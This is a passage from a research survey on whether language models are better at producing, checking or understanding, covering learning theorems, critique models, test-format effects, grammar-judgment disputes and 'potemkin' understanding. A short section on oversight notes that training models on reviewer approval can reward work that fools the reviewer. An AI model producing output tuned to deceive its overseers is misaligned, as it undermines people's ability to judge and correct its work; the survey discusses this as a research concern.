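The general proof needs a cleverer strategy than producing strings from the first language on the list that fits all the examples. That language may be too large, and examples from a smaller language inside it will never contradict it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm looks for languages that fit the examples and lie inside every earlier language on the list that also fits them. These form a chain in which each language contains the next, and the algorithm produces strings from the last one it has reached. The true language eventually joins the chain permanently. From then on, every language after it in the chain lies inside it, so the algorithm's output is always valid, even though the algorithm never identifies the true language.

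Naming a whole language is far more demanding than checking one answer. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a task closer to checking. A detector sees correct statements and can look up what a generator is able to output, and it must eventually decide whether the generator ever makes a false statement. With only correct examples, the detector can succeed exactly when identification is possible. Suppose a generator can output every integer. To know whether it makes mistakes, the detector would have to know whether the language contains every integer, which the adversary can prevent it from learning.

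Karbasi and colleagues also prove that detection is possible for every countable list if the detector is given wrong examples labelled as wrong. If the detector eventually receives every statement, labelled right or wrong, it can classify the generator as reliable until one of the generator's possible outputs is labelled wrong. The researchers see this as theoretical support for training with human feedback. The support is fairly weak, because the labels must eventually cover every possible statement and the detector can never confirm that no mistakes remain.

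### Some valid output or all of it

The theorems are compatible because they require different things of the producer. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm only has to produce some new valid strings. It can leave out other valid strings forever and still count as successful, as Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) point out in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. The bound by Kalai and colleagues constrains only a model whose output roughly matches the training text, and such a model has to write about subjects it knows little about.

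In the birthday example, a model that said "I don't know" about the 20% of people whose birthdays it doesn't know would make no errors and still give plenty of valid answers. But if the training text always gives a date, δ would rise to 0.2, which is enough to cancel the bound.

The original algorithm for generation in the limit may produce only a vanishing share of the true language. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026), researchers have since found an algorithm that covers at least half of the true language for any countable collection of languages. No algorithm can guarantee more, because it is not allowed to repeat strings that the adversary has already revealed. Panigrahi and colleagues also show that for some uncountable collections, no algorithm can be sure of producing even one correct string.

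Generation in the limit gives some support to the view that AI models are better at producing than at understanding, since an algorithm can learn to produce valid sentences without ever identifying which language they come from. But when the list of candidate languages is infinite, the theorem gives no fixed number of examples after which the mistakes stop, so it doesn't predict how a real model will perform after a finite amount of training.

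### Why AI developers rely on easy checking

Developers often train models with human feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the better-rated kinds of answers more likely. People can rate a program or a summary faster than they could write one, and sometimes they can rate work they could not have done themselves. The method depends on their ratings being a better guide to good answers than the model's existing tendencies.

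Some researchers hope that checking is also easier than making for work at or beyond the level of human experts. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued for this in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Leike aimed to align a system that could make more progress on alignment problems than people can, rather than to solve them all. One of his five reasons for optimism was that "evaluation is easier than generation", which he called a very general principle that also holds for alignment research. If he is right, people can let AI systems produce ideas and still judge the results.

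People may need help with that judgment, and models can provide it by writing critiques. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, propose a way to compare three abilities on one scale:

- Generation is the average quality of a single answer.
- Discrimination is the quality of the answer that a model picks when it scores several answers and takes the best.
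- Critiquing is the quality of the answer picked when the model writes a critique of each one and the answer with the least severe valid criticism wins.

The gap between discrimination and generation is one version of the generation-verification gap. It measures how much a model's judgment improves on its ordinary output. The gap between discrimination and critiquing matters for oversight because if a model can score answers well but cannot explain their flaws, a person has to take its scores on trust.

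Saunders and colleagues found that on simple tasks, using critiques to select answers gave better results than using discrimination. This doesn't show that the models could explain more than they could detect, because a person checked whether each critique was valid, while the discriminator had no such help and did not perfectly reproduce its training labels. The researchers therefore suggest a fairer comparison, in which a second model scores how helpful each critique is and a high score counts against the answer.

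Easy checking would also let models improve without people. A model could write many answers, keep those it judges correct and train on them, but this helps only if its judgments contain information that its ordinary answers lack. The theorems above do not show how much models gain from checking their own answers, so this has to be measured experimentally.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) appeal to this view in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, where they train three small models together. The models answer a problem in turn, each given the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the reference. Each earlier model then learns more from the exchange if its own answer did little to predict the reference. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems, without any answer key. But no model judges whether an answer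 is right, and the gain may come from pooling the models' different knowledge rather than from checking being easier.

### When errors are as hard to find as to avoid

Critics of this view point to long arguments with subtle mistakes, where finding a mistake may take the same expertise as avoiding it. Suppose an author gets each step of a 100-step argument right 99% of the time, and mistakes are independent. Only about 37% of these arguments will be free of mistakes. If a reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes and never objects to a correct step, about 90% of the arguments that pass review will be sound. If the reviewer catches only half of the mistakes, that figure falls to about 60%. A reviewer with the same blind spots as the author might catch none.

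Training can make checking harder. In a forum discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another of Leike's essays, one commenter argued that optimizing for research that looks good to a human reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. A reviewer who catches ordinary mistakes may miss those that survive thousands of rounds of selection for looking right.

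Leike accepts that the principle has exceptions. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he mentioned that encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and that people can sign their name more easily than they can tell whether a scribble is their signature. An audience member replied that digital signatures work the other way, since anyone can verify one but only the holder of the secret key can easily make it. Leike cares about whether checking is easier for the work that people want from AI, and he claims that it is for academic research, including alignment research. Another talk, *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, is more selective and argues that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others.

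Critiques written by models partly address the objection. A reviewer may need days to find the faulty step in a long argument but only minutes to confirm it once a model points it out. This works only if the model finds the flaw and reports it. If it reports no flaws, the argument could be sound, or the model could have missed a mistake.

Some fields have checks that don't depend on a reviewer's attention. Engineers can run a program on test cases. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that checks every step, so a proof's length hardly matters. Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP came with a Lean version. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. Most research plans and policy arguments have no equivalent check, and without one it is much less clear that judging is easier than making.

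People who do alignment research without AI also have to judge one another's proposals. If nobody could tell good proposals from bad ones, these researchers would struggle to convince anyone of their best ideas too. But training a model on reviewers' approval comes close to writing thousands of proposals and submitting whichever one a reviewer would like best, which human researchers rarely do.

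## The view that the test creates much of the gap

The first two views differ on whether production or recognition is easier for a model, and much of the evidence for both comes from comparing scores on two kinds of test. A third view is that this comparison can be misleading. Every test format requires some skills besides the one researchers want to measure, and some formats give away part of the answer.

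Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of questions. When it answers freely, it garbles a tenth of the answers it knows and scores 54%. When it picks from four options, it guesses on the other 40% and scores 70%. The scores differ by 16 points, although the model's knowledge is the same in both tests.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker manages to do with it on a given occasion. The sentence "The key that the guest who the manager had welcomed was found later" is missing a verb for what the guest did with the key, such as "lost". English speakers know that a clause needs a verb, but they easily lose track when one clause sits inside another. In one experiment, people judged sentences with this structure correctly only 47.1% of the time.

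Hu and Levy suggest a similar distinction for language models. A model's competence would be the information in the probabilities it assigns to sentences, and its performance would be how it responds to prompts. A model could then answer a question about a grammatical rule incorrectly even though its probabilities reflect that rule.

They also discuss an objection by the linguist Roni Katzir, who argues that a model's behavior directly reflects its competence. They take his point to be that a model's weights and the text so far completely determine its next-word probabilities. A person who misreads a sentence can take more time and reread it, but more time doesn't help the model.

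This is true of a single prediction, but a model that writes out its reasoning makes many predictions before it answers. Hu and Levy note that models can correct errors when they reason first or see worked examples in the prompt. The weights stay the same, so the earlier failure can't always have been a lack of knowledge. Katzir's objection raises the harder question of why sentence probabilities should count as what a model really knows. The same weights produce the probabilities and the prompted answers, so a researcher needs some reason to treat the first as knowledge and the second as a failure to express it.

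### Asking models about words and sentences

Hu and Levy compared probabilities with prompted answers in four experiments. They used three versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series.

The simplest task was to predict the last word of a sentence such as "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large wings". The researchers measured the probability of "wings" after the rest of the sentence alone, then again after a prompt that asked which word was most likely to come next. In another experiment, the models had to prefer "The archer released the arrow" to "The archer released the interview". The remaining two experiments used 735 minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

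Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. One of the few exceptions was the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted words best when given an instruction.

One of the grammar experiments compared the two methods unevenly. The direct method compared the probabilities of two sentences, while the prompt showed one sentence and asked whether it was good English. In the other grammar experiment, the prompt showed both sentences and asked which was better. Prompted scores rose for every model that did better than chance, so part of the original difference came from showing only one sentence in the prompt. The direct method still generally scored higher.

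A small follow-up in Chinese gave the opposite result. When GPT-3.5 chose between two Chinese sentences, its probabilities favored the right one 60% of the time, while its prompted answers were right 80% of the time. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may have benefited from the extra Chinese text in the prompt. If so, the prompt made the task harder in one way and easier in another, and a researcher could not have known in advance which effect would be larger.

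### Why small models may lose the most

Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for the difficulties a test adds to the ability it is meant to measure. A young child may understand what a character in a story believes but fail a test because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. Hu and Frank argue that language models face task demands too, and that these should affect weaker models more, as they do younger children.

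They tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. All were base models, not chatbots. The researchers compared an easier and a harder format on each of four tasks:

| Task | Easier format | Harder format |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a pattern in a grid of digits | Compare the probabilities of fixed answers | Write the digits |
| Problems with a tempting wrong answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer | Write the answer |
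| Predicting the last word of a passage | Measure the word's probability directly | Measure it after a question about the next word |
| Telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences | Compare the probabilities of the sentences | Ask which sentence is more correct |

Models generally did worse in the harder formats, and the difference tended to be larger for smaller models. This relationship with size was statistically significant for every task except the problems with a tempting answer. In Pythia, one of the five model families, the gap stayed about the same at every size on several tasks. The researchers also tested OLMo 7B on two tasks at ten points during its training. On both tasks, the model did well in the easier format earlier than in the harder one.

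Guessing could explain some of this pattern. Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, and did not correct for chance. Suppose a model knows 10% of the answers. It scores 10% when it has to write the answers itself. When it chooses between two options, it guesses on the questions it doesn't know and scores 55%, so its odds are 11 times higher. A model that knows 80% of the answers scores 80% and 90%, so its odds are only 2.25 times higher. The measured gap therefore shrinks as models improve, even though both models can write out every answer they know.

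This problem affects the first two tasks, in which one format has options and the other doesn't. The grammar task avoids it because random guessing scores 50% in both formats. But the interaction in the grammar task was only just significant (*p* = 0.046), and the gap was fairly flat for two model families that stayed near chance whenever they had to answer a question. Word prediction, which involves no guessing between options, gives the strongest support for the claim that task demands hurt small models most.

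### A dispute over 80 sentences

The disagreement about formats was sharpest over whether language models know grammar. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested two versions of GPT-3, known as davinci2 and davinci3, and an early ChatGPT. They asked each model ten times whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct, which gave 2,400 answers. The sentences covered eight grammatical phenomena, and half were ungrammatical.

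The models were right 57.2% of the time, and 74.7% of their answers were "yes". Davinci3 answered "yes" 89.1% of the time. Given its accuracy of 55.6%, it must have accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and more than 80% of the ungrammatical ones. The models also often changed their answers when given the same sentence again. Dentella and colleagues put the same question to 80 native speakers, who did much better on the ungrammatical sentences, gave steadier answers and improved with repetition. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules.

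In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied that the test also required the models to know what "grammatically correct" means. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. With this method, davinci2 and davinci3 scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except center embedding, the nested structure of the sentence about the key. The difference in probability within a pair also predicted which sentences people accepted.

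Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. Dentella and colleagues had marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the people who judged sentences of this type accepted them. Such disagreements are a general problem for grammar tests. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) notes that benchmarks built from templates contain pairs for which native speakers' judgments do not match the intended contrast.

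The tests also differed in that the models could reply as they liked, while the people had to press one of two keys. Hu and colleagues gave four models the exact instructions that people had seen, which asked for a "C" or an "N". The bias toward "yes" disappeared in all but davinci2. Davinci2 and davinci3 were still near chance, but the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people.

In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that a person can judge one sentence without seeing another. If probability reflects grammar, they argued, some cutoff should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cutoff they found in the new data classified only 58% to 60% of the sentences correctly. They also pointed out that the scoring had counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct reply because it ended in "C". They gave only this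 example, so it is hard to tell how much such replies raised the scores.

The two davinci models therefore have very different scores depending on the method:

| Method | davinci2 | davinci3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether a sentence is correct | 59% | 56% |
| Ask again with the instructions that people saw | Near chance | Near chance |
| Apply the best probability cutoff to single sentences | 60% | 58% |
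| Compare probabilities within a pair | Near 100% except on center embedding | Near 100% except on center embedding |

The comparison of pairs is good evidence that the models had learned something about these rules, since a model that had not would not be expected to favor the grammatical sentence so consistently. But Dentella and colleagues were right that these models could not reliably judge a sentence when asked, and matching the instructions did not change that. Both sides also drew conclusions about whether models have human-like language, which neither method settles.

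### Why comparing pairs works when a cutoff fails

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain the difference with a simple model of how people produce sentences. A speaker first has a message in mind and then expresses it, usually grammatically but sometimes with an error. If *m* is the message and ε is the chance of an error, then roughly

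log *P*(grammatical sentence) ≈ log *P*(*m*)

log *P*(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ log *P*(*m*) + log ε + *c*

The term *c* depends on how many different errors are possible and how likely the neighboring messages are, but the researchers treat it as constant. When two sentences express the same message, subtracting one line from the other removes log *P*(*m*) and leaves only the drop in log probability due to the error. When the messages differ, the difference in their probabilities can easily outweigh the effect of the grammar.

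Suppose that 1% of sentences contain an error and that the error can take ten equally likely forms. Each faulty version of a sentence is then about a thousand times less likely than the correct one. If the correct sentence for a common message has a probability of one in a million, each faulty version has a probability of about one in a billion. The correct sentence for a rare message might have a probability of one in a trillion. Within each pair, the correct sentence is more likely than the faulty one, but the faulty common sentence is about a thousand times more likely than the correct rare one, so no probability cutoff can separate the correct sentences from the faulty ones.

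The researchers tested this account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. In English, they used GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B, which preferred the grammatical sentence in about 80% of pairs. When the researchers mixed all the sentences together, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after adjustments for length and word frequency. Guessing would give 50% on both measures. Controlling the message therefore helped, but pairs were far from a perfect test on these larger datasets.

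Hu and colleagues suggest that this overlap may be a case of the generative AI paradox, because models almost always write grammatical sentences but their probabilities separate good sentences from bad ones poorly. Their own account makes this much less puzzling, since the same probabilities can produce both good writing and a poor cutoff. In the example above, 99% of what the model writes is grammatical, yet some faulty sentences are more likely than some correct ones.

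In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) changed the endings of sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" to make them ungrammatical ("water cold"), odd ("cold tears") or nonsensical ("cold laptops"). The eight models they tested consistently gave the nonsensical endings lower probability than the ungrammatical ones, and the odd endings about the same probability. This counts against treating low probability as a special mark of bad grammar, since the ungrammatical endings should then have been the least probable.

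The account by Hu, Wilcox and colleagues would predict this, since a craving for cold laptops is a very unlikely message. The experiment shows that a researcher can't infer bad grammar from a drop in probability alone. It is weaker evidence against using carefully matched pairs, in which both sentences convey the same message.

Probabilities may also fail to reflect some of what a model has learned. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that a probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences better than probability did. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (Li and Kim, 2026) found that such probes worked better on larger models.

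### Formats that make a model look better

A multiple-choice format can also raise a model's score in several ways without any change in what it knows. The simplest is elimination. A model that knows none of the answers but can always rule out two of the four options will be right half the time if it guesses between the other two. Chance correction still gives it a score of 0.33 rather than 0, because the correction only accounts for guessing among all four options.

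The options can also change the task from solving to checking. Solving *x*³ + *x* = 30 takes some algebra or a search, but if the options are 2, 3, 4 and 5, a model can try each one and find that 27 + 3 = 30. The question may be a good test of whether a model can check a solution, but the score is misleading if people take it as evidence that the model can solve equations without help. People who hold this view can explain the higher score as an effect of the format, while people who think checking is easier than making can explain the same score as an ability to check.

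Options can even give the answer away to a model that never sees the question. A question writer might make the right option longer or more precise than the others, or write three wrong options that are all variations on the right one. Chandak and colleagues' small model scored 41% on the ten-option MMLU-Pro without seeing the questions. Suppose another model scores 70% when it sees the questions. Its corrected score is 0.67 if the baseline is the 10% expected from random guessing, but 0.49 if the baseline is 41%. The true value may lie between the two, since other models may rely less on such clues.

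Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching as an alternative. The model answers without seeing options, and a second language model judges whether the answer means the same as a reference answer. The first model therefore can't eliminate options or use clues in them. The second model doesn't need to work out the answer, so its job is easier than ordinary checking, but it still has to judge what counts as the same answer, such as whether "Volvo" matches "Volvo Buses" in the question about the Volvo B58. Some questions also make no sense without their options, such as those that ask which of four statements is true.

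Comparing probabilities can also overstate what a model can do. In one of Hu and Frank's problems, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. On problems like this, the small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, while the larger models strongly preferred the tempting one. But the small models had a much stronger preference for answers that were neither. On a test with only two options, they get credit for many problems that they would get wrong in some other way if they wrote freely.

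### Gaps that the format cannot explain

Some gaps appear even when the format stays the same. GPT-5 did worse on Calderon and colleagues' reverse questions, although it wrote free answers in both directions. The extra demands of writing an answer can't easily explain this gap, even if the format mattered for many of the models.

The experiment in which models predicted the output of working programs is another example. DeepSeek-V3 did much better on its own programs than on o1's, even though the instructions and scoring were the same. Perhaps o1's programs were harder to trace, but that would be a difference in the material, not the format.

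Comparisons between models and people are harder to interpret. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, people and GPT-4 chose from the same answers, and people usually did better. But the same test can make different demands on different test-takers. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues borrow an example of an unfair test, judging a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube.

This reply can be overused. Dentella and colleagues object that if researchers can dismiss any test a model fails as unsuitable, no result could count against the claim that models have human-like language. Hu and Frank partly answer this objection by predicting that the gap between formats shrinks as models improve, which tests could show to be false. But they admit that their idea of a task demand is informal. Without a clearer definition, a researcher can decide that a format was demanding after seeing models do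 badly on it.

Whether a demand is a distraction also depends on what people want from the model. The wording of a question is a nuisance to a linguist who wants to know whether a model has learned a rule, but a company that wants a model to find errors in its documents needs it to answer such questions. Davinci3 rejected only about one in six of Dentella and colleagues' ungrammatical sentences, so it would have been a poor proofreader even if it gave those sentences lower probabilities than grammatical ones.

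## The view that a model's concepts do not hold together across tasks

A fourth view is that a model may have no single understanding of a concept, because its answers about the concept conflict from one task to another. People who blame the test for a gap usually assume instead that the model has some definite knowledge, which a better test would reveal.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then showed it a verse whose first line ended in "out" and asked for the missing last word of the third line. GPT-4o supplied "soft". Yet when they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it seemed to recognize that they don't. The researchers give this as an example of what they call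 potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

### Why an exam can work for people and fail for models

An exam can't ask about every possible haiku, but Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few questions are enough to test whether a person understands the concept, because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of orderly ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku.

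To state this precisely, the researchers take the set *X* of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that labels every text in *X* as valid or invalid. One interpretation, *c*, is correct. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of texts with this property:

if a person could hold *f*, and *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*

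A person who gets all the keystone questions right must therefore have understood the concept.

Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and others accept any poem with three lines. Two questions then form a keystone set. One asks whether a 5-7-5 poem is a haiku, which the first group would wrongly deny, and the other asks about a poem with three lines of four syllables, which the second group would wrongly accept. But a model might apply the right rule to most poems and miscount the syllables in any poem about winter. It could answer both questions correctly and still get many other poems wrong. A potemkin is any text that a model gets wrong despite answering the whole keystone set correctly.

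Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystone questions are a valid test for models if models can misunderstand a concept in the same ways as people. This condition is slightly stricter than necessary, since the questions would also work for a model with only some of the human misunderstandings. But they can miss misunderstandings that no person has, because nobody designed them to catch those.

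A model that gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right should get about 95% of another random sample of them right. But its score is weak evidence of how well it will do on other tasks, such as writing a haiku, unless its misunderstandings resemble people's.

### Defining a concept and using it

The researchers tested 7 models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They treated a correct definition as the keystone, and the models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. For the concepts that a model had defined correctly, they measured how often it failed at three tasks:

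- Classifying, a form of recognition, in which the model says whether an example is an instance of the concept.
- Producing an instance under extra conditions, such as one about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity".
- Editing an example so that it becomes an instance of the concept or stops being one.

The overall failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing. The classifying rate is the highest because the researchers doubled the raw error rate, which was about 27%. They did this so that guessing, which classifies half of the examples correctly, would have a failure rate of 1. They did not double the other two rates, because a model has little chance of producing a correct example by luck.

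Whether the models were worse at classifying or at producing therefore depends on the scaling, at least overall. The domains differ a great deal, as the averages across the seven models show:

| Domain | Classifying, raw | Classifying, doubled | Producing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Game theory | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Psychological biases | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

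Literary techniques are the only area where the scaling changes which task the models failed at more often. On either scale, they failed more often at producing in game theory and at classifying with psychological biases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes writing or editing examples of biases, yet it misclassified about 31% of them.

The tasks may explain much of this. In game theory, a model might have to write a 3×3 table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes in which nobody could gain without someone else losing. A model could understand the concept and still get the numbers wrong. Classifying the biases, by contrast, meant making judgments, such as whether a Reddit post's author showed naive cynicism.

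### Whether a model accepts its own examples

A model that defines a concept correctly and then misuses it might have a wrong but consistent idea of the concept, or several conflicting ideas. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate query, they asked each model whether what it had written was an instance. A model with a consistent but wrong idea of haikus as 5-8-5 poems would write poems in that pattern and then classify them as haikus.

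The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. The researchers doubled this rate to get an incoherence score of 0.22. Overall scores ranged from 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. On game theory alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, slightly worse than guessing.

A model may be better at judging than at writing, as people who think checking is easier than making would expect. This would explain some of the cases more simply than the researchers' view that the model has conflicting notions of the same idea. A model that tries to write a slant rhyme (a near rhyme), gets it wrong and then correctly rejects it may have had the same idea of a slant rhyme both times. The verse with "soft" fits this explanation too, since GPT-4o got the definition and the judgment right and failed only at writing.

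A second procedure needs no hand-labelled examples. The researchers had a model write five related questions for each MMLU question it had answered correctly. The model then answered its own questions, wrote versions of those answers with a subtle error, and graded all of the answers.

In one case, Claude asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. A model that rejects an answer it meant to be correct has made a mistake in either the answer or the grading. The procedure misses wrong answers that the model then accepts, so the researchers call the result a lower bound.

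The average was 0.62, again after doubling, so the models' grades were unexpected about 31% of the time. This lower figure bounds the share of cases with a mistake. The altered answers are also designed to be hard to tell from correct ones. A model that misses a subtle error may just be bad at proofreading, even if its understanding of the concept is stable.

The two procedures rank the models quite differently. o3-mini had the lowest incoherence score but scored 0.66 on the second procedure, worse than GPT-4o's 0.46. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that reasoning models are more coherent but do no better on the second procedure, and says this is hard to explain. The difference may arise because models chose their own examples in the first procedure and could keep them simple, but had to look for hidden errors in the second.

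### Objections to the evidence

The LessWrong post's author objects that students often memorize definitions without being able to use them, so a correct definition doesn't prove understanding even in people. West and colleagues gave people and models the same questions, but Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people who can define a concept misuse it. They reply only with selected examples of mistakes that, in their view, a person who understood the concept would not make. The post's author guesses that people would fail less than 20–30% of the time, but nobody has tested this on these questions.

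In the proceedings version of the paper, Mancoridis and colleagues also simulated a stricter keystone, which required a model to define a concept and then classify up to four examples correctly. They then checked whether a model that passed could answer ten more questions about the concept. The share of concepts for which it answered all ten correctly rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four examples. They call the improvement modest, but answering all ten correctly is a demanding standard. A model that gets 85% of such questions right, with independent errors, would get all ten right only about 20% of the time.

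Some separate evidence suggests that people and models go wrong in different ways. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compared the rules that people and models gave for abstract puzzles. Some of these rules were correct but not the ones the puzzles' designers intended. Models mentioned objects much less often in these unintended rules than in the intended ones, while people showed no such drop. This supports the premise that models misunderstand things in ways people do not, but it does not show how common potemkins are.

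The labels are also a weak point. The researchers graded the definitions and much of the literary work themselves. For the biases, they hired experts through the freelance site Upwork and used the majority view of three experts on each of 40 Reddit posts. The LessWrong post treats this method as close to a joke. Using real posts is defensible, but a short post may not contain enough information to show whether its author has a bias, and a model loses points whenever it disagrees with the majority.

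The post also accuses the researchers of doubling the error rates to make them look bigger. This accusation is unfair for classifying, where doubling the error is equivalent to the usual chance correction. The post then wrongly halves the rates for producing and editing, which the researchers had never doubled.

The benchmark is also small. Each model wrote only one example per concept in the production task, so its failure rate in a domain depends on about a dozen answers or fewer. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025.

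Researchers also dispute what counts as understanding. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) distinguish accounts based on what a system can do from accounts based on what it has inside. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls. One looks up stored observations and is right 83% of the time, while the other applies a physical formula that ignores air friction and is right 76% of the time. The look-up program may understand falling objects better on the first kind of account, but the formula program does on the second.

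Mancoridis and colleagues define understanding by a model's behavior, as giving the right verdict on every relevant text. They also conclude that models contain conflicting representations, but they tested this claim about models' internals only through the models' answers. Keyon Vafa, one of the co-authors, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that researchers have no consensus on what it would mean for something to understand.

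### Tests on newer models

The closest thing to a repeat is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), one of whose authors led the original work. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. The models' answers were consistent about 94% of the time when they had written a valid example and 83% of the time when they had written an invalid one. The average is close to the 89% consistency in the 2025 incoherence test, although the concepts and instructions differed.

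Other tests gave worse results. In one, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" became the right answer, and then solve it. GPT-5.2's score, corrected for chance, was only 0.13. In another, models that had written a correct answer with incomplete reasoning judged that reasoning incomplete only 46% of the time, slightly below chance.

The good results are hard to interpret because in ten of the twelve tests the consistent reply is always "yes". Even for an invalid example, the model is asked whether the text is an invalid example, so a model that always said yes would score 100% on these tests. In the 2025 test, the model was asked whether the text was an instance, so the consistent reply for a non-instance was "no". This may be why GPT-4o was the least coherent model in 2025 but came close to perfect agreement on several of the 2026 tests. Mancoridis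 and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to agree.

They also found that consistency doesn't make a model reliable. More consistent models repeated more of a set of clinician-confirmed medical mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for medical exam scores. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on it.

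Several other 2026 papers report that newer models fail to apply things they can state. *KLEAR* (2026) varied how much application a question required while keeping the underlying knowledge fixed, and none of the eight models did better at the most demanding level than at the one below. Giving the models that knowledge fixed most errors at the lower level, where seven of them scored at least 83.3%. More errors remained at the most demanding level, where scores ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%.

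A failure to apply knowledge doesn't have to be permanent. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) examines models that recognize what people believe but fail to act on it, and tests whether hints, worked examples or brief training help. According to the paper, if they do help, the model can do better than its usual answers suggest, but it may have lacked some of the necessary knowledge beforehand.

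### Failures with no fixed direction

The other three views each predict a direction for the gap. One predicts that models will be better at producing than understanding, another that they will be better at checking answers than producing them, and the third that they will do better in the easier format. On the potemkin view, a model that passes one test of a concept could fail any of the others, and the failures should vary across concepts and models.

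An experiment on business strategy shows how an average can hide such failures. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), models had to describe a good strategy for competing in a market and carry one out. GPT-4.1-mini described correct strategies about 30% of the time but carried one out only once in 135 attempts. With one kind of prompt, GPT-5-mini did each 25.9% of the time, and the paper concludes that its gap had closed. But the paper's table still lists a gap of 14.8%, which seems to be the share of cases in which the model described the right strategy and then failed to follow it. If so, the model must have acted correctly after a wrong description equally often, and the two kinds of mismatch cancelled out in the averages.

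The reversal between game theory and psychological biases also fits the potemkin view, but people who blame the test can explain it by differences in task difficulty. They have more trouble explaining why models fail at different stages of the same task. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), three models had to work out the rules of an invented physical world, restate them in a usable form and make predictions. Claude Opus 4.7 stated the rules correctly but sometimes dropped or distorted one when restating them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures began at the first stage, while GPT-5.5's came at the prediction stage. Each model had only five trials, so the pattern could be partly due to chance.

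Scattered failures could also be random errors by a model with a good grasp of the concept. To check this, Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 of their tests five times each. On tests where a model's answers conflicted in most runs, they conflicted in about 88% of the runs, so most of these failures were not random. They could still come from questions that are hard for the model, and repeating a question can't distinguish that from a conflict between the model's concepts.

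## Five measures of the gap, worked on one example

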